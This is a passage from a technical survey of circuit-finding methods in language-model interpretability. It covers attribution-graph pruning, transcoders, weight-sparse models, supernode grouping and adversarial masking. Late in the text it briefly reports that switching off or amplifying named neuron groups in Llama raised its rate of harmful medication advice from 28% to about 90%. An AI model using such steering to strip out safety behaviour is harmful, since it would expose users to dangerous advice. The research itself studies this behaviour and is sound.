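Graphs small enough to read have little effect on either score. Both scores average over the share of edges kept, from 0% to 100%, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely below that size and were perfect above it would have a distance of about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is still about 325 edges. Both the single gradient and blended inputs have a distance of 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task in that model, yet in Hanna and colleagues' experiments the two methods' circuits of up to 1,000 edges recovered only about 60% of the behaviour.

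## Making the remaining graph small enough to read

Pruning alone rarely leaves a graph that a person can read. For example, the circuits found by multi-granular node pruning still contain thousands of neurons. Some researchers therefore replace neurons with learned features or train a model to use fewer connections. Others group nodes with similar roles into a supernode and draw the group as one node.

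### Replacing neurons with learned features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced MLP neurons with the features of an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer, the transcoder takes the vector that enters the MLP block and computes the activations of a very large number of features, nearly all of which are zero. It then uses the active ones to predict what the MLP blocks will output. A feature in layer 5 can contribute to the predicted output of layer 5 and of every later layer. With aᵏ for the feature activations in layer k, and a separate matrix W for each pair of layers:

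predicted MLP output in layer n = W(1→n) a¹ + W(2→n) a² + … + W(n→n) aⁿ

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. Anthropic researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on a given token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model than Haiku, has 36,864 neurons, and almost none of them have an activation of exactly zero on a given token.

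Letting a feature contribute to several layers also shortens the graph. Models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer, and a transcoder trained on one layer at a time needs a new feature for each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. However, if the original model builds up the signal in steps, the shorter graph leaves those steps out.

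The predictions are also imperfect, with an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the researchers replaced the research model's MLP blocks with the transcoder, the top token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the model was very confident or wrong.

To study a single prompt, they therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an error node, which has no inputs and no interpretation. They also hold the attention weights and the layer-norm rescaling at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

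edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Even for a short prompt, it can have millions of edges.

### Pruning by influence on the output

Ameisen and colleagues prune this graph in four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to one.
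2. Compute each node's influence on the output. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to 80% of the total.
4. Recalculate the influences on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the node it enters times that node's influence, and keep the top edges, up to 98% of the total.

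If A is the matrix of normalised edges, then A contains all paths of one step, A² all paths of two steps, and so on. With I for the identity matrix, the sum over every length has a simple form, so one matrix inversion covers all the paths:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose the output takes 75% of its input from feature P and 25% from feature Q. P takes half its input from R and half from S, while Q takes all its input from S. Ignoring whatever feeds R and S, the influences are 0.75 for P, 0.25 for Q, 0.375 for R, and 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625 for S, which add up to 2. P and S together have 69% of the total, and adding R would bring it to 87.5%, so at a threshold of 80% the algorithm keeps only P and S. It removes Q despite its direct edge to the output, and keeps S, which influences the output only through P and Q.

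This avoids a weakness of Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, which apply the threshold to an edge's share of the next node rather than its share of the output. Taking absolute values also lets a feature that suppresses the answer rank highly. But two paths that cancel each other will both look influential, even if their combined effect is zero.

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their own as arbitrary. The table shows how the node threshold affects one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness here is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, that comes from nodes in the graph and not from error nodes or pruned ones. (This differs from Wang and colleagues' test, which ablates parts of the circuit.)

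| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

With the default settings, pruning typically cuts nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while the share of behaviour explained falls by only about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers built an interactive viewer that lets a reader follow one path at a time.

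Some gaps in the graph are unrelated to its size. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show the interesting part, why the model attended to that word, because the method treats the attention weights as fixed. When a prompt with scrambled spelling asked for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

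### The case for keeping neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need learned features at all. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored the model's components on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring components, replaced the rest with their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

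They compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a vector with a few active features and reconstruct it from them. (A transcoder instead predicts an MLP block's output from its input.) The hundredfold reduction in circuit size from using neurons instead of MLP outputs closed much of the gap with autoencoders. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits. With RelP, which treats the nonlinearities as fixed multipliers, the difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, although the model has 458,752 at each token position.

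The advantage of neurons over MLP outputs also held when the researchers scored components without contrasting sentences, and in two Gemma 2 models. But agreement is a simple task, and the test ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads still worked normally. The 200 neurons are a small part of the calculation only if we don't count the heads.

The edges are a bigger obstacle for a reader. To score them, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much of the output passes through each connection:

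flow from s to t = (share of t's activation that comes from s) × (t's attribution score)

If t adds 2 to the logit difference and s supplies 30% of t's activation, the flow is 0.6. Keeping the roughly 100,000 edges with the largest flows gave a faithfulness above 80%. The paper describes these edges as 10% of the candidates, but a thousand neurons have at most 499,500 pairs, and 100,000 is 20% of that. If the percentage is right, the circuit has at most about 50,000 edges. Even 50,000 edges would be 50 per neuron, and people in the 2020 experiment failed to find paths in graphs with six.

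The choice between neurons and features depends on more than the number of nodes. The main argument for neurons is that they are part of the model, so a neuron graph has no reconstruction error and needs no auxiliary network. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for the 9B version. To follow a model through its training, a researcher would have to train a new transcoder, or adapt the existing one, at each stage.

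Learned features also have interpretation problems. One is splitting, in which a concept breaks up into several overly specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Another is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. For example, a feature for US cities might be inactive on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features.

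The argument for features is that neurons are harder to label. Arora and colleagues give each neuron two automatic descriptions, one for positive and one for negative activations, and the results vary greatly. One neuron in the agreement circuit activates on plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task. Another activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A third neuron's description lists "car", "short" and "interesting". A reader may learn less from a graph of 200 such neurons than from a graph of features, even if the two are equally accurate.

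Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat neurons by a wide margin on automatic measures of interpretability and on how much of the graph they explained. But they selected neurons by setting all activations below a fixed threshold to zero. As Arora and colleagues object, this leaves out the obvious alternative of keeping every neuron and pruning by attribution. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders but not with cross-layer transcoders. Neither comparison shows which graph is easier to read at the same accuracy.

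### Training a model to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this choice by training models whose neurons have few connections in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually lowered the number allowed. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. (Draye and colleagues' sparse post-training also removes connections by training, but only attention edges, and it starts from an existing model.)

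A neuron in such a model can take input from only a few entries of the residual stream and can change only a few. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons, and it gives the entries of the stream a meaning they lack in an ordinary model. The edges of the graph are the remaining weights, so they are the same on every prompt.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a switch for every node, as in the learned-mask methods, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given accuracy. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

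The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects both single and double quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening quote, and the second as its value, so it copies the quote type to the end of the string. The head's output then raises the logit of the matching quote. In a forum post introducing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao writes that many of the circuits are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard.

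In another circuit, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The full model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each, partly on removing leftover nodes by hand. The circuits are also more connected to the rest of the model than their drawings show. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. In the bracket circuit, six components have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. The researchers think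 it would be hard to trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The comparison with dense models has only partly held up. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, trained similar models on short stories and found that the sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and by a smaller margin. The post also tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a sensible task with pronouns. The post used zero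 ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original work. Still, a circuit's small size may be partly due to the pruning method as well as the model.

The biggest drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are unlikely to reach the level of the best dense ones, and that they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also made it worse at predicting code.

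They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. If this approach scales, researchers could learn about a dense model by reading the sparse model's graph, though the result would again depend on the accuracy of the translation.

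### Grouping nodes into supernodes

Whatever the units, several nodes often do nearly the same job on a given prompt. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so drawing them as one supernode loses little. On a prompt about capitalisation, the same grouping would hide relevant differences between the features.

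An edge between two supernodes has to summarise many edges. Ameisen and colleagues take the share of each target node's input that comes from the source group, and average these shares over the target group. They give more weight to nodes that take more of their input from outside their own group. Suppose a target group has two nodes. The first takes all its input from outside, 40% of it from the source group. The second takes 80% from the first node and 20% from the source group. The edge is then

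(1.0 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (1.0 + 0.2) = 0.37

A plain average would give 0.3. The weighting keeps the second node, which mostly repeats the first, from diluting the edge.

They formed the groups by hand. They tried clustering features by their output vectors or their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they wanted. They acknowledge that manual grouping is slow, somewhat subjective and likely to lose information. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released the whole procedure as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, for models of up to 14 billion parameters, but users still have to pick out, group and label the nodes themselves.

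### From Dallas to Austin

The most thoroughly studied example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering it takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers had found features for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They also excluded 12 neurons that turned up on every dataset and at many positions, much like the ones Katz and Belinkov had noticed in GPT-2. This left 257 neurons. From these they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

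| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the neurons respond to or promote | Steering changed the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. | yes |
| State | 6 | "state" in English or in several languages; statehood | no |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | phrases about capitals | yes |
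| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" | yes |

Some of the labels describe a neuron's role on this prompt better than its behaviour in general. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has a description that doesn't mention Austin.

The researchers tested the groups by steering them, which means multiplying their neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if the group provides the state used in later steps. Multiplying the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group by a factor between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

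Steering the groups shows that they affect the answer in roughly the way their labels suggest, but not that the six groups would be enough to produce it. The researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions, knowing which steps the earlier study had found, and the readable graph leaves out 234 others. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

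### Clustering neurons by what they do

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the manual steps with a system of the same name that finds the neurons, groups them and describes the groups. For every prompt, the system first gives each neuron two lists of numbers. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

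Researchers usually label a neuron from the words on which it is most active and the tokens it directly promotes. This can miss more distant causes and effects. In a sample of Llama's neurons, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain their activations well only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often affect predictions at later positions. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

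To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine between their input lists and the cosine between their output lists, sets any negative value to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input cosine × output cosine / (input cosine + output cosine)

If both cosines are 0.9, the similarity is 0.9. If the input cosine is 0.9 and the output cosine is 0.1, the similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the two neurons push the output in opposite directions, the similarity is 0. This matters because neurons that respond to the same words often have opposite effects, which would partly cancel out when steering a group containing both kinds. ADAG averages the similarities over all prompts on which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a network of similarities into groups. The user chooses the number of groups.

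On the state capitals dataset with 64 groups, the method almost never put neurons with entirely opposite effects together. With k-means, a common clustering algorithm, about 10% of the pairs within groups had opposite effects, and the groups were far more uneven in size. The method's groups still weren't sharply distinct. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each neuron is much closer to its own group than to any other, was 0.19.

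Language models then write two descriptions of each group, one of what activates it and one of what it does to the output. A second model reads each description and predicts the numbers in the corresponding list, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. On eight groups that people had formed for the Dallas question, automatic descriptions of the inputs averaged 0.774, and an expert's averaged 0.779. For the outputs, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because each was the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring.

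Arora and colleagues then ran the whole system without human help. Normally the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labeled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing a "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing most other groups had little effect. The system had found the two steps again. Its graph has many more than six groups, though, and shows only the 50 strongest edges between them.

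The capitals question was a convenient test because people already knew the answer. The researchers also analyzed a less familiar case, a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give harmful advice about medication. In their setup, 28% of its replies were harmful. When they switched off a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" and normally steers the model towards safety, the rate rose to 88%. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The two changes also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21% and 13%, respectively, so they did some general damage.

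### Asking a language model to group the nodes

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach. They note that annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In their system, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes groups. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each feature to a group or leaving it out. Finally, it merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones.

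They tested it on Gemma 2 2B, using single-layer transcoders and 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Half had a US state as the middle step and half a country. The system produced a supernode for the middle step on 97 of the 100. It missed the right features in two of the remaining graphs, and the third pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the middle-step supernodes made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

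Patel and colleagues also compared the system's groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group. The table gives results for grouping the full graph and for grouping only the 50 most influential features, which made the system's groups about as large as the human ones.

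| | Picking the feature | Picking the texts | Features per group | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| System, 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| System, full graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | not reported | not reported |

Part of the system's lead at picking the feature comes from having formed its groups by reading those same descriptions. Picking the texts is a fairer test, and the system did about as well as people on it. The number of groups barely grew. These graphs had about 585 features each, and the system grouped around 208 of them into about eight supernodes and left out the rest.

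The same graphs show that a pruning threshold is a poor guide to a graph's size. The researchers had pruned them at a node threshold of 0.7. The same threshold left only 27 nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, though the models, transcoders and prompts were all different. For the capitals questions, Patel and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4 to reduce the graphs to 40 to 80 nodes.

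Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about 5 cents and a larger one about 60 cents, which is cheap enough for exploration. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model choose the ten most interesting, and judged two of those worth reporting. In one, the model predicted "Fork" after "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". The graph had supernodes for rivers, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was already preparing to name a river.

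The system groups nodes by what they mean and ignores their layers, their token positions and the edges between them. Two features with similar descriptions can therefore end up in one supernode even if one activates the other, and the step between them disappears from the graph. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier studies had found.

Labels for arithmetic features have also been wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought, from text examples alone, that one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity over all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, they saw that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers have no such complete set of inputs for checking the labels of most features, like those related to refusing harmful requests.

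## Whether a pruned graph describes the model

Even a small graph with accurate labels may not show how the model reached its answer. Suppose one part of a model adds 3 to the logit of "her", a second adds 4 to "his", and a third subtracts 4 from "his" when the subject is a woman. A graph with only the first part predicts "her" correctly, but it omits how the model ruled out "his".

The usual faithfulness test can't detect this omission because it ablates everything outside the circuit at once. This removes the second and third parts together, and "her" still wins. If we removed only the third part, "his" would win by 4 to 3. So the test shows that a subgraph can reproduce the answer, but to find out whether the model needs the other parts, we have to remove them in other combinations.

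### Splitting the weights into subcomponents

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran such a test on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The nodes of their graphs are pieces of the model's weight matrices, not neurons or heads. Their method approximates each matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

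Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction v is in its input and adds a matching amount of the direction u to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms in superposition. One subcomponent can also span several attention heads. The decomposition of this model uses about 10,000 subcomponents.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero at a given position. To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask. With g for its importance and r for a number between 0 and 1,

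mask = g + (1 − g) × r

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is always fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. Ordinary masking sets every r to 0, so each mask equals the importance and the unimportant subcomponents are off. Random masking picks each r at random. Adversarial masking uses gradients to search for the values of r that damage the output most. In the pronoun example, it would turn the second part on and leave the third off.

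Training the decomposition with adversarial masks also prevents it from becoming a lookup table, with a separate set of weights invented for each training text. Each set would produce the right output for its own text and be labeled important only there. Ordinary masking would give this table a perfect score, although the invented weights would reveal nothing about the model. Under adversarial masking the table would fail, because weights invented for other texts would interfere when switched on. For the same reason, graphs that pass the adversarial test should still work when researchers merge them, which they would have to do to describe the whole model.

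### Six subcomponents or 150

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances, rewarding a high probability for "her" and penalising the number of subcomponents kept. They did this once with ordinary masks, once with random masks, and once with random and adversarial masks together. They also pruned a graph for "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The table shows the probability of the right pronoun for each graph under each type of mask.

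| Prediction and pruning method | Subcomponents | Ordinary masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| "her", random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", random and adversarial | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-part graph looks like a good explanation. One of its two paths carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the attention block in layer 3, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". A reader might conclude that they do all the important computation and that the rest of the model only interferes, since removing the rest makes "her" more likely.

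The adversarial test contradicts that conclusion. With the six subcomponents fully on, some settings of the others make "her" almost impossible. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the paths that lead to other words. Ordinary masking hides this because it switches off the competing paths along with whatever suppresses them. The researchers didn't work out what most of the 150 subcomponents do, so they offer suppression as an explanation without having traced it step by step.

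The six-part graph is accurate about what it includes, since its subcomponents are almost exactly the ones with the strongest connections along the two main paths of the 150-part graph. It identifies the main routes to "her" but leaves out most of the other computation that affects the prediction. Even the larger graph is incomplete, since adversarial masks lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

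The pruning objective probably explains some of the overshoot. It rewarded a probability as close to 1 as possible, so a graph that gave a higher probability than the model scored better than one that matched it. An objective based on matching the model's full distribution over next tokens would have penalised the six-part graph for giving "her" a probability of 0.895.

### The missing attention layer

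The second case is the prompt "< u , v >", where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Ordinary pruning kept 14 subcomponents for this prediction, while adversarial pruning kept 158, and 162 for the less likely prediction that the bracket closes after "u". The 14-subcomponent graph again gave the right answer with ordinary masks and failed completely with adversarial ones.

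The 158-part graph contains five subcomponents that write the output of layer 1's attention at "v". As a check that doesn't depend on adversarial masks, Bushnaq and colleagues removed these five from the full model, and the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the five from the graph, the probability fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks but stayed at about 1 with ordinary masks. Someone relying on ordinary masks would have concluded that layer 1's attention was unnecessary, even though the model can't do the task without it.

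The larger graph includes parts that are not specific to brackets. One subcomponent of layer 3's attention is essential, but the researchers think this is probably because it sets the typical size of later activations. Removing the rest of that layer's attention outputs from the model lowered the probability only to 0.498. A reader of the 158-part graph would have to separate these general-purpose parts from the ones that track the open bracket.

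### Whether adversarial masks are too strict

The model never runs with some of its weights switched off, so any ablation, including the ordinary masks that produced the six-part graph, describes states that never occur. One could object to the adversarial test for this reason, and it goes further than ordinary masking because it searches for the most damaging combination of weights to switch off.

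Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a perfectly strict test would be unreasonable. In superposition, circuits that are inactive on a prompt still add a little noise, which normally almost cancels out. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 from a logit at random. Their total is usually around 0.3 in either direction. If an optimiser switches off every circuit that subtracts, the remaining 500 or so add about 5. This changes the prediction, although none of those circuits had a real role in it.

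The researchers limit this problem when they train and evaluate the whole decomposition by making the optimiser use the same masks for many texts at once, so it can't tune them to the noise on one text. This safeguard probably helps less when pruning for a single prompt, as in the princess example. The result also depends on how long the optimiser searches. Over a batch of ordinary texts, the decomposed model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, by 3.8 after 80 and by 25 after 160. The tests of the princess graphs used four steps. A longer search might have kept more than 150 subcomponents and a shorter one fewer, so 150 isn't a count of the parts the model uses.

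The researchers don't have a full answer to how much robustness a graph needs, but they suggest it should depend on which combinations of parts someone might want to remove, for example to edit the model. By that standard, the princess example is hard to judge. The six-part graph did very well with random masks, so the masks that break it must be uncommon, but an optimiser took only four steps to find one. The bracket example is stronger evidence against small graphs, because removing one layer's attention outputs from the model was enough to show what ordinary pruning had missed.

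### What this implies for earlier circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same fault is likely wherever researchers choose a subgraph without adversarial masks, which would include much of the work on circuits. In a forum post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they write more cautiously that the result "casts some doubt" on the subnetworks found by most other methods. They single out methods that learn a mask for each part and then use those masks as the ablation, because these methods test only one combination.

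This is a prediction about earlier circuits, since the researchers didn't run their test on any. There is some reason to expect it to hold, because small circuits for the Mary-and-John task often omit the heads that lower the right name's logit, circuits can omit backup components and still reproduce the answer, and VISIT's graphs omit the less active neurons.

Many earlier circuits may be less affected, for three reasons. Most of them have to work on a whole set of prompts, whereas the six-part graph had to work on only one. ACDC and Edge Pruning compare the circuit's predictions with the model's whole output distribution, so a circuit may score worse if it drops the parts that suppress other words. And most methods replace a removed component with its average or its value on a contrasting prompt, which keeps some of its usual effect, whereas the masks here remove weights entirely.

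Even before it is pruned for a particular prediction, the decomposed model with ordinary masks predicts text only as well as the original did after 9.4% of its training. The model is also tiny by current standards. A reader of the forum post questioned whether the approach would find the most important circuits, since it looks for parts that matter on few tokens, but the important ones may be useful on many.

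### How the replacement value changes the circuit

Wang and colleagues described their Mary-and-John circuit as a set of edges, but they ablated nodes to get its reported faithfulness score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%. Ignoring the token positions lowered the score, and so did replacing components with their values on other prompts instead of with averages. Using more prompts to compute the averages raised it.

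The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model leads by 4 logits on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit leads by 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first when scoring their circuit. Miller and colleagues found that computing the percentages first gives that circuit substantially higher scores.

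An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. The circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent on some prompts, presumably because the full model's lead on them was close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst cases too.

The choice of replacement value can determine which circuit is correct. One of the compiled transformers used to test ACDC calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The edge from its input to its attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, but replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so the circuit can omit it. ACDC had seemed to do poorly with values from other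 prompts because the reference circuits it was scored against assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to match, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly. In their view, neither set of reference circuits is the right one until a researcher decides whether working out the positions is part of the task.

The same disagreement occurs in trained language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing, and the effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because their activations hardly varied between questions.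 The model depended on their nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital. The common check of comparing against random neurons would not have revealed this.

### Contrasting prompts and metrics

When a method contrasts prompts, the choice of prompt can matter as much as the replacement value. The study that first described GPT-2's greater-than circuit contrasted prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with versions in which the first year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita point out that a model still has to compare numbers after "01", since "00" would be wrong. Their information flow routes used nearly the same heads on both versions. When they changed the ending to "00", so that no two-digit ending had to be ruled out, the greater-than heads became less important. They take this as evidence that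 patching results depend on the experimenter's choice of template.

Their test measured how often heads appeared in the routes and didn't repeat the patching with "00". A head can be equally active on two prompts but pass on different information, such as which years are too early. Unlike a count of active heads, patching can detect that difference. This may be why the original study found the heads even with "01".

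Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compared many of these choices at once to find out whether two analysts documenting the same system for the EU AI Act would arrive at the same explanation. Mahale searched for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published software or papers. The combinations varied in scoring method, ablation, contrasting prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt format and sample of prompts. Just under half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit.

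The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. Mahale also summarized each circuit by its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Two circuits picked at random had different summaries 73% of the time.

| Setting held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
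| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Contrasting prompts | 70.9% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Circuit size has a larger effect than any of these settings. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and among circuits of equal size only 27% of pairs led to different statements, compared with 42% for random sets of edges. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing small circuits with large ones, but a researcher who fixed the size would still often be unsure where in the model the behaviour takes place. The study covers one task in one small model.

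### Several circuits for one behaviour

Some of these disagreements may have no right answer, because more than one circuit can meet the same standard. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

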